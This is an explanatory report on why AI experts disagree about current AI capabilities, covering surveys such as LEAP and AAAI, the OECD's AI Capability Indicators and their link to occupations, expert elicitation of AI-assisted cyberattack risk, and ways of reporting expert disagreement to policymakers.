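LEAP's panelists agreed that AI systems sometimes give false information but disagreed about how much this matters. The optimists expected document search, tools and automatic checking to reduce errors enough that only a minority of experts would still call them serious. Others thought errors would still be an important constraint in fields such as medicine and law, even with these aids. Both groups could be right about the same system, because an error rate that is acceptable for planning a holiday may be far too high for choosing a drug dose.

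The length of the task matters too. Suppose a system makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, and any mistake it fails to correct ruins the result. If it corrects none, it will complete a one-step task 99% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it notices and fixes nine in ten mistakes, its success rate on the long task rises to about 90%. Panelists complained, among other things, that models "don't know what they don't know", and this effect may be partly why so many of them saw the inability to notice errors as the central unsolved problem.

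People who disagree in this way need to name an acceptable error rate and then measure the actual one. Murphy and colleagues suggest a sensible default in another LEAP question, which counts a capability as achieved if an AI system is typically at least as reliable as people who do the task professionally and costs no more. Bessiere, Hoos and Kambhampati would presumably want a higher standard for a system controlling a train. Measurement can show whether a system meets either standard, but the choice between them depends on how much risk is acceptable.

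### Old and private information

Some experts disagree because they have seen different evidence. University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, and Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reported the results the following April. Reasoning models appeared in between, so any opinions about the best systems were out of date before most readers saw them. The best score on FrontierMath, which LEAP's panelists had to forecast, rose from 19% in April 2025 to 29% in August.

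Experts disagree more when only some of them can see unreleased results. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said that AI was "very far away" from having anything serious to say about the Millennium Prize Problems. Five months earlier, Demis Hassabis had said that a solution was close. The president was probably summarizing the published evidence fairly, while Hassabis could also see his own company's unreleased work.

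To resolve a disagreement like this, a company could show its partial results in confidence to a few independent mathematicians, who would then say publicly whether the claim was reasonable. Giving all respondents the same recent results before they answer would also help, but experts can still disagree considerably, at least about the future. When Murphy and colleagues did this for their forecasting questions, differences between experts still accounted for 51% of the total variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

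### Theories of what current methods can do

Experts with the same information may still have different theories of how AI works. Richard Sutton argued in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. LEAP's optimists make a similar case that the weaknesses of 2025 are mostly temporary. They think more computing power, larger models and more data can improve reasoning, memory and even performance in the physical world, and they point to how much reasoning systems improved in a single year.

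Alan Mackworth, who chaired AAAI's chapter on robots and other AI with physical bodies, thinks that something more basic is missing, namely learning by interacting with the world. Texts leave out the everyday knowledge that writers and readers share, and a system that only reads or watches videos cannot learn how to act. Such a system typically learns which things occur together, while one that acts in the world can test what causes what. Mackworth sees no fundamental obstacle to human-level machines.

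Others think the missing part is symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. In AAAI's survey, 61.8% of respondents to the reasoning questions thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists other gaps the AAAI panel saw in current systems, including long-term planning, continuous learning and a structured memory of events. LEAP's pessimists say such weaknesses are connected, so developers may not be able to fix them one at a time without a new design.

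Most of AAAI's respondents doubted that scaling would lead to AGI, but most of the experts AISI interviewed expected it to be enough. AISI chose its experts largely because they held this view, since it wanted to study what might stand in the way of AGI in the fairly near future. It warns readers that these experts do not represent the full range of opinion.

Some of this disagreement will be resolved over time, but only if people first agree on what counts as a current method. Suppose a language model proposes steps in a proof and a separate program checks them by formal logic. People who believe in scaling will credit the model, while those who favor symbolic AI will credit the checker. A developer could examine this question now by running the same model with and without the checker and publishing both results.

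### What the results of 2026 changed

A success in 2026 refutes an earlier claim that the ability was many years away or that existing methods could never provide it. It does not show that someone was wrong about the systems of 2025, which may have lacked the ability.

The claims most clearly proved wrong are about mathematics. The mathematician on LEAP's panel who thought the AI of 2025 could not do creative work accepted that it could get new results with known techniques, but only ones that top mathematicians would find very easy. The Navier–Stokes proof came about a year later, 15 months after the Clay president called such a proof "very far away". Panelists who said that such a proof needed an entirely new architecture also look wrong, unless OpenAI's system differs from earlier ones more than is publicly known.

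Most of AISI's interviewees thought a major shortcoming of current systems was that they failed to produce original insights of scientific value. In mathematics, the strong form of this claim is now hard to defend. A weaker form is still defensible, because a finished proof does not show how much its central idea owed to earlier human work. The Clay Institute also chose the problem, so the proof is not evidence that AI can identify questions worth asking.

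The agent results weaken two more of the 2025 complaints. LEAP's panelists said that AI systems could not divide up work and carry it out in parallel, but OpenAI's agents did so on the Navier–Stokes problem. Those agents all worked for one company on one goal, so panelists who worried about systems with different owners and conflicting interests could still be right. AISI had written that people kept an advantage on tasks lasting more than a few hours. In its later cybersecurity tests, the best models reached 14 hours with 80% reliability, so this is no longer true in that field.

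Other positions are almost unaffected. Mackworth's argument was about acting in the physical world, so a proof about fluid flow has no bearing on it. The complaint about shallow reasoning explicitly excluded mathematics and coding. In Epoch AI's tests in November 2026, no model met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff, which suggests that ordinary office work is still difficult for AI. The AAAI chairs' concern also remains, because a formal checker can guarantee that a particular proof is correct but cannot guarantee what the same model says about medicine.

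The 76% who doubted that scaling would lead to AGI have not been proved right or wrong. Progress on hard problems has probably been faster than many of them expected, but their claim was about general ability.

### Who counts as an expert

Only 76 of the 339 AI experts on LEAP's panel were computer scientists. Another 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on policy. Economists may be good judges of whether a limitation reduces AI's economic value, which was LEAP's test for a serious limitation, but they have no special knowledge of whether the latest model can read a chart. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four groups' forecasts. Technical expertise may add little to such forecasts, or all four groups may have relied on the same public information.

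Researchers' opinions differ more by employer on some questions than on others. In the 2022 survey, 82% of academics thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of respondents in industry. Company staff know the most about the newest systems, and they often gain financially when people think well of those systems. One LEAP panelist dismissed optimistic predictions about mathematics as coming from "corporate spokespeople with vested interests", but the prediction in question later came roughly true.

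Academics have interests too, although people mention them less often. A researcher who has spent decades on formal logic or robots knows the weaknesses of language models in those areas unusually well, but also benefits if funders believe the weaknesses are serious. Of the people who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 79% said the topic was relevant to their own research. People who find a topic important are therefore overrepresented among those judging its importance, though this doesn't make them wrong.

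Few of the people invited to these surveys take part. LEAP pays experts $2,000 a year, but its participants included just 61 of the 719 computer scientists on its list (8%) and 57 of the 1,640 people from industry (3%). Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered.

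Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups and less to overrepresented ones, and their main results hardly changed. This eases concern about the effective altruists more than concern about the laboratories, because weighting assumes that the few laboratory employees who answered think like the many who did not. Those working on the most advanced unreleased systems may be the least free to reply.

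Recent experience with AI systems may matter more than seniority or citations when judging what AI can do now. Survey organisers could ask respondents which models they have used in the past month and for what tasks, then report recent users' answers separately. If those answers differed greatly from everyone else's, out-of-date knowledge would be a likely cause, though the gap could also arise because enthusiasts use new models more.

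## Scales that combine test results with expert judgement

The OECD no longer relies only on ratings from expert panels. Its AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025, use test results where they exist and expert judgement for the many abilities that have no benchmark. Researchers at the organisation SaferAI combine the two differently, by asking experts what a benchmark score implies about the risk of real harm.

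### Nine abilities with five levels each

The indicators track AI's progress in nine human abilities, from language to robotics. For each ability, specialists described five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago (level 1) to everything people can do (level 5). The OECD gives typical tasks for each level. For manipulation, a robot at level 1 packs cereal boxes that are always in the same place. At level 2 it puts toy blocks from a table into a container, at level 3 it sets a table, at level 4 it unloads a dishwasher, and at level 5 it helps a person get dressed.

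OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that the levels are ordered by how difficult they are for AI and mark differences in kind, not just gradual improvement. The specialists first divided each ability into dimensions. Language has six: meaning, modality (such as speech or text), the number of languages, knowledge, reasoning and learning. Each language level covers all six dimensions, so someone has to decide how to rate a system that reaches level 3 on some but only level 2 on others.

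The OECD has published two versions of its rule for assigning a level. *Overview of current AI capabilities* requires a system to reliably have "most aspects" of a level, but the chapter on method requires "all aspects". The difference can change a rating by a whole level. Large language models had most of what level 3 in language requires, but they reasoned poorly, made things up and could not go on learning after training. The experts placed them on the threshold and rated them 3. Under the stricter rule, they would presumably have been rated 2.

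The specialists then looked for tests to match the levels. In language, for example, essay scoring is a typical task for level 3 and dialogue for level 4. The table shows the OECD's ratings of the best systems in November 2024, with the main evidence for each. (Metacognition means judging one's own knowledge and reasoning.)

| Ability | Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Benchmarks for about half of some 40 types of language task |
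| Social interaction | 2 | Analysis of well-known systems, such as ChatGPT and Sony's AIBO robot; few benchmarks |
| Problem solving | 2 | Five to ten benchmarks for each level, human tests and example systems |
| Creativity | 3 | Example systems; no comprehensive benchmark |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Three benchmarks, with an estimate of the metacognition each question requires |
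| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Analysis of the systems' designs |
| Vision | 3 | 120 applications and judgements about 32 component abilities |
| Manipulation | 2 | 11 benchmark tasks; no comprehensive benchmarks for levels 4 and 5 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Published research, workshops and interviews; few benchmarks |

Standard tests exist mostly for the middle levels, so experts often had to estimate the higher ones without good measurements. The evidence is therefore thinnest around levels 4 and 5, where the OECD will need it most as AI improves. Even where there was more evidence, some of it was opinion. For the 32 component abilities in vision, the specialists combined their own reading of the research with a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT's ratings.

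### Reading the ratings

Each rating applies to the best AI systems of any kind, not just language models. The OECD rated creativity at level 3 partly because of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that found surprising strategies, but considered language models typical of level 2. It rated problem solving at level 2 because of specialised programs that plan logistics or check designs by formal logic. Language models could take in problems written in ordinary language, a level 3 skill, but the kinds of problem they could handle were closer to level 1.

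The experts chose level 3 for vision because it was the highest level at which some systems worked robustly. A rating therefore does not describe the average system. Half of the 120 vision applications were at level 2, and only three were at level 4.

All nine ratings are 2 or 3. The OECD calls this an indirect consequence of how it built the scales, with what AI could already do at the bottom and what it could not yet do at the top. A rating of 3 out of 5 therefore does not mean that AI has 60% of human ability, and a 3 in vision and a 3 in creativity may not be equally close to human performance.

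### What the reviewers criticised

Twenty-five researchers in AI, psychology and education reviewed the scales in late 2024. Some assessed the whole framework, and others assessed the scales in their own fields. The OECD accepted that the evidence is uneven, because language and vision have had benchmarks for decades while social interaction and creativity have hardly any formal tests.

It also accepted that the scales compare AI with different groups of people. In creativity, level 4 matches the general population and level 5 matches world-class creators, so most people would not reach the top of the scale. In vision, level 5 is ordinary human eyesight. An employer who wants to know whether AI can replace a typical worker would have to look for level 4 in creativity and level 5 in vision.

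The abilities overlap as well. Level 3 in problem solving includes working out other people's intentions, which is also part of social interaction. The example for level 3 in metacognition is a robot puzzling over an unfamiliar door handle, which involves problem solving too. The same weakness can lower several ratings, and the experts did not always agree about how hard it would be to fix. Critically evaluating one's own knowledge should help prevent made-up answers. It comes at level 3 in metacognition, but made-up answers disappear only at level 5 on the knowledge scale.

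The OECD listed most of these problems as work for later versions. In its November 2025 technical report, it responded to the reviewers and included a draft scale for consciousness that it had left out of the published set. The scales remained a trial version.

### The update planned for 2026

The OECD planned to update the ratings at the start of 2026. It also planned to recruit a panel of experts, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, and survey it monthly from 2026 about abilities that public benchmarks do not cover.

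In June 2026, the project's page, OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no revised ratings and no panel, and the published ratings were 19 months old. Early that year, OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still described the indicators as a beta version and named keeping them up to date and linking them to jobs as the two priorities. The work on jobs did go ahead. The OECD presented a database of occupations in April, in a conference session called *AI's Implications for work* (2026), and in May it published a measure of occupational exposure, which was still the newest publication on the project's page in June.

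Other expert bodies have had the same difficulty. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, began as a yearly publication. Its team added shorter updates in between because a year was too long to wait, as the title of Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* suggests.

### The problem-solving rating two years later

The OECD's experts placed AI at level 2 for problem solving after considering a preview of o1, an early reasoning model, which they found still too brittle for level 3. Level 3 includes questions in mathematics, science and medicine put in everyday terms, like the word problems in exams for people. Eight months later, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in September 2026 OpenAI's agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

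OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, which summarises a yearly review from Stanford University, adds that several models now match or exceed human baselines in competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions, and that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the best score of 80.9% that OpenAI reported in February 2026, and with so many faulty tasks in the benchmark, a score near 100% would probably be partly due to memorised answers. But even a system that scores 80.9% is a large improvement on those the OECD's experts rated.

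Part of the gap between the rating and these results exists because the rating is out of date. The best models now have little trouble with exam-style word problems, so problem solving would probably be rated level 3 today under the "most aspects" rule. A new round of ratings could close this part of the gap.

But a new round would not make the rating reflect everything AI achieved in 2026. The scale puts problems stated in a field's usual terms at level 2. Taken literally, that includes the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the hardest in mathematics, because mathematicians state it in precise technical terms. Solving it therefore gives no reason to raise the rating. The levels depend less on how hard a stated problem is than on how much the system must work out for itself about a messy situation. Progress in software is better evidence for a higher level, because a system that fixes a program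 from a bug report must first turn somebody's description into a technical problem.

Level 4 requires common sense and the ability to notice problems in a complicated social setting. A model that can prove theorems could still be rated below level 4 if it could not see why two colleagues had stopped cooperating. The rating also stays down, however quickly the OECD updates it, because a model must perform reliably across the whole ability.

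This requirement makes sense for an education ministry that wants to know whether AI could take over most of what a teacher does. It is much less suitable for a regulator worried about cyberattacks, because one narrow skill can make a system dangerous. Publishing two ratings for each ability would help, one for reliable performance across the whole ability and one for the best performance on any important part of it. The two ratings would probably differ widely for problem solving.

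The delay could be shorter if software did more of the matching of tests to levels. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes an automated method that rates the demands of each benchmark question on 18 scales. It bases these ratings on the content of the question, whereas item response theory infers difficulty from which systems get the question right. In a trial with 15 language models and 63 tasks, the method predicted well which individual questions a model would answer correctly, even on unfamiliar kinds of task. The method still requires benchmarks, so it would do little for the top levels of manipulation or creativity.

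### From ratings to occupations

In May, the OECD (2026) published an exposure measure that compares the nine ratings with the levels each occupation requires. The OECD calls the shortfall the AI Capability Gap index. A small gap means AI is close to having the abilities the occupation needs. The measure covers roughly 900 occupations, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026).

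The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* describes how to obtain the capability levels that jobs require. People who know the jobs judge a sample of occupations and tasks, and statistical and AI methods extend their judgements to the rest. In the OECD's example, a teacher who adapts lessons to different pupils needs level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. The OECD calls these early judgements tentative.

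According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative work has the smallest gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. Work that depends on judgement, social interaction or varied physical activity has larger gaps. Jobs can have the same total for different reasons. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives the example of a data entry keyer and a warehouse worker, who may both be highly exposed, one to language systems and the other to robots. The OECD does not present the index as a forecast of job losses.

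Suppose that the index adds up the shortfalls, and that AI is rated at level 3 in language and level 2 in the other two abilities. The teacher's shortfalls are then 2, 3 and 2, which makes 7. If the problem-solving rating is wrong and AI is actually at level 3, the total is 6, and the teacher's work still looks far out of reach. The same correction matters more for a clerk who needs level 3 in problem solving and nothing else that AI lacks. The clerk's total falls from 1 to 0, so AI now has every ability on the list that the job requires, although the job had seemed to need a person.

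A mistake in AI's rating shifts the results in the same direction for every occupation that needs more than the published rating, so averaging over 900 occupations does not remove it, while a mistake about what one occupation requires affects only that occupation. If the problem-solving rating is one level too low, the index overstates the gap by one for every occupation that needs level 3 or above but is unaffected for those that need only level 2. Work that requires a lot of problem solving would look safer, compared with routine work, than it is.

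This may matter for the OECD's results, since the newest ratings it had listed when it published the measure were from November 2024. The International Labour Organization (ILO) warns in *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) that exposure indices vary widely with the method. It finds that recent indices based on AI's capabilities tend to show high exposure in analytical and managerial jobs as well as administrative ones. The OECD's index also shows high exposure in administrative work but puts occupations that involve complex decisions among the least exposed. An outdated rating could explain some of this difference, though the broad definition of problem solving probably explains more.

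### From benchmark scores to risk

The OECD's ratings don't show how much more damage criminals could do with a new model. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot study that tried to answer part of that question. In its scenario, a criminal group has used a fraudulent email to get into a large American company's systems and now has to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that, without AI, the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step.

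The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five of the competition tasks in Cybench. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest of the five and 330 minutes to solve the hardest. For each task, the researchers asked the experts to assume it was the hardest one a language model could solve, and to estimate the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. The experts followed the IDEA protocol and had 15 minutes for each task.

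Of the 20 experts the researchers invited, seven answered every question, and two of those had misunderstood the questions. The other five thought the models of the time would raise the criminals' chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They thought a model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

The wide range at the top came largely from a disagreement between two groups that had held separate discussions. On the fourth task, the final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60% in one group and 33% and 33% in the other. The average was 48%, though no one gave that estimate. Members of the first group argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from a model that can solve such problems. Members of the second group said that competition tasks are neat and isolated, while real malware has to cope with many connected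 problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

Discussion seems to have moved the groups further apart. Their average estimates for the fourth task differed by 18 points before it and by 25 points afterwards. With so few people, the result may depend a good deal on who talked to whom. Discussion also corrected an apparent misunderstanding. One expert lowered an estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30%, after everyone else had started between 25% and 35%.

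Later evidence supports both sides. Novices in the laboratory trial gained much less from AI than forecasters had expected, which fits the cautious group's view that strong test results do not translate directly into help for people. But in AISI's 2026 tests, models took over a simulated company network without human help, and a criminal's lack of skill matters less if the model can carry out most of an attack.

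Murray and colleagues point out several weaknesses of the pilot. The tasks came in order of difficulty, so some experts felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. The question did not specify how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, or whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Some tasks take people a long time because they are tedious, which led one expert to lower the estimate for the third task. Cybench also soon had little room left to show further progress, since the best score had reached 82% by the end of 2025.

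### Modelling a whole attack

For the successor to the pilot, the team estimated the damage from complete attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the expected yearly damage as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the attacker's chances of completing each step after completing the earlier ones. The researchers use statistics and past incidents to set starting values for attacks without AI, and a specialist reviews them. A panel of experts then estimates the values for about five levels of AI capability. Each level is represented by a benchmark task that a model at that level solves more than nine times out of ten.

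Breaking an attack into parts makes each estimate easier to discuss, but small errors multiply. If experts overestimate all four quantities by 25%, the expected damage comes out at 2.4 times the true value (1.25⁴). More steps also mean more work, since one scenario with ten quantities and five levels requires every expert to make 50 judgements, each with a range and a level of confidence.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts and asked the nine who took part about a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. To cover all nine models, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, so for most of the scenarios the judgements about how much AI helps attackers came from an AI. One human expert checked its answers for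 implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, the model's probability estimates were close to the human experts'. It estimated a smaller increase in quantities such as the number of attackers, and it gave narrower ranges. Nobody knows which estimates were more accurate, so the similarity shows only that the model can imitate expert opinion on some questions.

The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and the disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Carelessness may also have contributed, since one expert's figure with AI was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

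The researchers run their simulation many times, each time taking all the values from one randomly chosen expert, so the results can show opposing views that an average would hide.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time increased the expected damage, and systems that could solve every benchmark task increased it much further. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, partly because they had no suitable benchmark for some steps, such as deceiving employees, and relied on programming and hacking tasks instead. Comparisons between scenarios may be more useful than the totals, for example in deciding which defences to strengthen first, but they depend on the same judgements.

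Such estimates are hard to check. In one experiment, the researchers secretly changed three of the 12 baseline probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that an expert can recognise a wrong figure for attacks without AI, which can be compared with past cases, but the experiment involved only one reviewer and did not test the estimates for attacks with AI. The researchers also propose comparing predictions with recorded losses from year to year. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and damage did not rise, they would have reason to revise the model, although better defences could also have prevented the rise.

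## How to report expert disagreement to policymakers

In their work for the OECD, Baret and colleagues call expert consensus "highly desirable", partly because policymakers can use it more easily, but they also think it vital to tell policymakers about real debates among computer scientists. These aims conflict whenever the experts disagree. If a team keeps adjusting its questions and counting rules until the ratings converge, readers of the final figure will not know how far apart the experts were. But reporting every difference may leave a minister with 15 opinions and no clear way to reach an overall answer.

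Baret and colleagues think a single estimate is usually more useful than many individual ones, but would allow two or three if the experts belong to distinct schools of thought. Someone still has to check whether they do, since experts on AI often give different answers because they have understood the question differently, and a list of their answers will not show this.

### The formats in use

Averages and majority verdicts are the shortest formats, but both can hide a split like the one over numeracy. Publishing the full distribution avoids this problem. For example, LEAP's median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less. However, a distribution does not explain why the experts disagree, and readers can choose the end they prefer.

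The Clark Center at the University of Chicago asks a panel of economists whether they agree with a statement and how confident they are, from 1 to 10. The OECD modelled its planned panel on this one. The Center publishes the plain vote, the vote weighted by confidence, and each economist's answer by name. Suppose six of ten economists agree with a confidence of 3, and four disagree with a confidence of 8. The plain vote is 60% in favour, but the weighted vote is 18 out of 50, or 36%. Readers can tell from a gap this large that the majority is unsure. They can't conclude that the minority is right, because confident people are not always more accurate, as the 2022 survey of language researchers showed.

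The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, rates evidence as limited, medium or robust and agreement as low, medium or high, then uses both ratings to choose a level of confidence. Separate ratings would also be helpful for AI, because experts can disagree either because they lack evidence or despite having plenty. The OECD's 2021 numeracy ratings would probably count as "limited evidence, low agreement", and the obvious remedy would be more tests. "Robust evidence, low agreement" would suggest that the experts have different definitions or theories, differences that more tests might not resolve.

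Scenarios let a report present different theories separately. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws on new OECD research to describe three plausible paths for AI up to 2030: progress could slow or stop, perhaps because data or energy run short; continue at its recent pace; or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. Since each path has a possible cause, a government can watch for signs of it. But a hurried reader who sees three scenarios without probabilities may take the middle one as the forecast.

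### Reports that many experts write together

A written report has room to explain who disagrees and why, but its writers still have to decide which disagreements to include. More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers had full discretion over the text and used the reviewers' comments they thought appropriate. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor. Readers therefore get the writing team's judgement of the field, which the other contributors may not all share.

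In 2025 the United Nations set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI with a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) represents "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point. *Governing AI for Humanity*, by an earlier UN advisory body, used nearly the same disclaimer but called the agreement a "majority consensus". Neither disclaimer defines its term, so readers cannot tell whether 21 or 39 members of the present panel supported a given finding.

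In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) accuse the panel of playing down its internal disagreements. They want it to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it handles minority positions, and set out competing views with the basis for each. They also point out that the panel warns against letting developers assess their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them.

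The panel does report some conflicting findings. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other work, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects in different institutional settings. That may be right, but the studies might also differ in their methods or the workers they cover. Separate ratings for evidence and agreement would have given readers some idea of how confident the panel is in its explanation.

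United Nations University (2025) notes that people often compare the UN panel with the IPCC. One difficulty for the IPCC is that governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. Tucker and colleagues say it is unclear whether the UN panel's work will face similar filtering.

Publicity can also blur the difference between a group's findings and its leaders' opinions. The panel warns in its written summary that weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In the United Nations (2026) press release, co-chair Maria Ressa goes further, calling the risks to societies, security and the human species "too high". She is entitled to this view, but a minister who read only the release could easily mistake it for the finding of all 40 members. The panel has time to adopt clearer rules before its first comprehensive report, planned for 2027.

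### One set of ratings in four briefings

The numeracy ratings show how much the format can matter. Suppose an education minister must decide whether adult courses should keep teaching everyday mathematics, and receives the views of the OECD's 15 experts in one of four briefings.

The first briefing contains only an average. Five experts gave answers between 0% and 20%, four between 80% and 100%, and six in between, so the average must lie between 29% and 65%. Placing each expert at the middle of their range gives an average of 47%.

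The second briefing contains the majority verdict, which was yes on 35 of the 53 questions with a majority, or 66%. Adding the OECD figures by difficulty would make this briefing more puzzling, because the majority thought AI could answer 67% of the easiest questions, while an adult at Level 2 gets 89% of them right.

The third describes the two camps and the six experts between them. The fourth uses the experts' written reasons and their discussion to give one answer for narrow systems and another for a general system.

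| Briefing | What the minister reads | What the minister may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The experts' average rating is about 47% | AI is worse than the average adult, who scores 57%, so the courses should continue |
| Majority verdict | AI can answer 66% of the questions | AI is better than the average adult, so the courses may be a waste of money |
| Two camps | Five experts think AI can do very little of the test, four think it can do nearly all of it, and six are in between | Nobody knows, so it is best to wait or to ask the experts who are easiest to agree with |
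| Two answers | A team could probably build narrow systems for these questions, but no general system can yet handle this range of problems | Employers may automate fixed calculations such as mileage claims, but people still need to deal with unfamiliar ones |

The first two briefings use the same ratings but support opposite decisions. The minister's comparison in the first is also mistaken, because the 47% measures the experts' confidence and the 57% is a test score, but the minister couldn't tell this from the briefing. The third is accurate but gives the minister little to act on. In the fourth, most of the disagreement disappears.

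The fourth briefing has weaknesses too. It has no percentages, because the OECD never asked for separate ratings of narrow and general systems. It also depends on how someone interpreted the experts' reasons, and another reader might have interpreted them differently. It would have gone out of date quickly, since by September 2022 the four specialists in mathematical reasoning expected AI to be able to pass the whole test within about a year. The briefing should carry a date and advise the minister to ask again soon.

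### Whether to average the experts at all

David Keith, who worked on climate policy, argued in 1996 against routinely combining experts' judgements. If two experts have different theories of how something works, at least one of them is wrong, and their average may describe a world that neither theory allows. The share of experts who hold a view depends on whom the organisers invited, and is not the probability that the view is correct. If the OECD had added five more optimists with average ratings of 90%, the panel's average would have risen from 47% to 58%, just above the average adult's score, without any change in AI.

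Granger Morgan's 2014 article on the use and abuse of expert elicitation recommends that when experts hold very different theories, an analyst should work through the decision separately with each expert's view. If every view leads to the same decision, the disagreement does not matter for that purpose. If the views lead to different decisions, the policymaker needs to know which assumption causes the difference.

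The usual objection to reporting expert estimates separately is that decision-makers need one number. A finance ministry, for example, has to put a single figure in its budget. If analysts don't combine the estimates, a busy official will, probably with less care, or will use whichever estimate suits the minister. Combined estimates also have a reasonable record. In the 2022 tournament, the group's median was more accurate than individual forecasters.

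An average can be the best basis for a decision even when it is certain to be wrong. Suppose one theory implies that a country will need 1,000 retraining places, another implies 9,000, and both seem equally likely. If the ministry pays for 5,000 places, it will be wrong by 4,000 either way. But if the harm grows with the square of the error, 5,000 is still the best choice. The harm will be 4,000², or 16 million units. Choosing either 1,000 or 9,000 gives an even chance of no harm or 8,000², which is 64 million units, so the expected harm is 32 million.

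This argument works for decisions that allow a sensible middle course, such as the size of a programme, but not when half-measures are useless or a regulator must either permit or forbid a product. It also assumes that the experts have answered the same question. The 47% in the numeracy example mixes opinions about two kinds of system, so it is not a good estimate for either. It seems best to separate the questions first, then give the average and range for each, and check whether the views at either end would change the decision.

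### How wording changed two results

LEAP's panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert put the chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario at 23%. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out that LEAP had instead asked what percentage of its panelists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030.

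The two questions can have quite different answers. Suppose an expert sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if progress is rapid, and 10% to choose it by mistake if it is not. The expected share of the panel is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. That is the expert's best answer because the institute scores forecasts by squared error. If it used absolute error, the same expert's best answer would be the median, which is 10%.

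Some panelists probably answered the wrong question. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what LEAP was asking. One superforecaster admitted misreading it. The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but nobody can determine how each respondent understood the question.

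The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a vote of the panel because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, while a vote gives a definite result for scoring the forecasts. It also replied that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. titotal accepts that this was one question of 18, but it was one of the few about AI progress in general and probably the one that outsiders most wanted to quote. The suggested remedy is to ask experts directly how likely each scenario is, and then add a question about the panel's vote for scoring. In 2026 the institute asked for the chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The answers to that question are at least probabilities, but they still combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel.

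The choice of scenarios may also have affected the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* objects that respondents had only three scenarios to choose from. Even the one labelled "slow" included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. Experts who expected less than that had no accurate option, and the label may have led others to expect more.

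The other dispute concerns a summary that left out most of the forecasters' reasons. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with a baseline that superforecasters set in 2024. In February 2026 the institute described superforecasters on its blog as "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting, because their median date for AI to beat the baseline was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that this misrepresents them. In the full report, many of the superforecasters who gave early dates explained that beating the baseline would not mean much.

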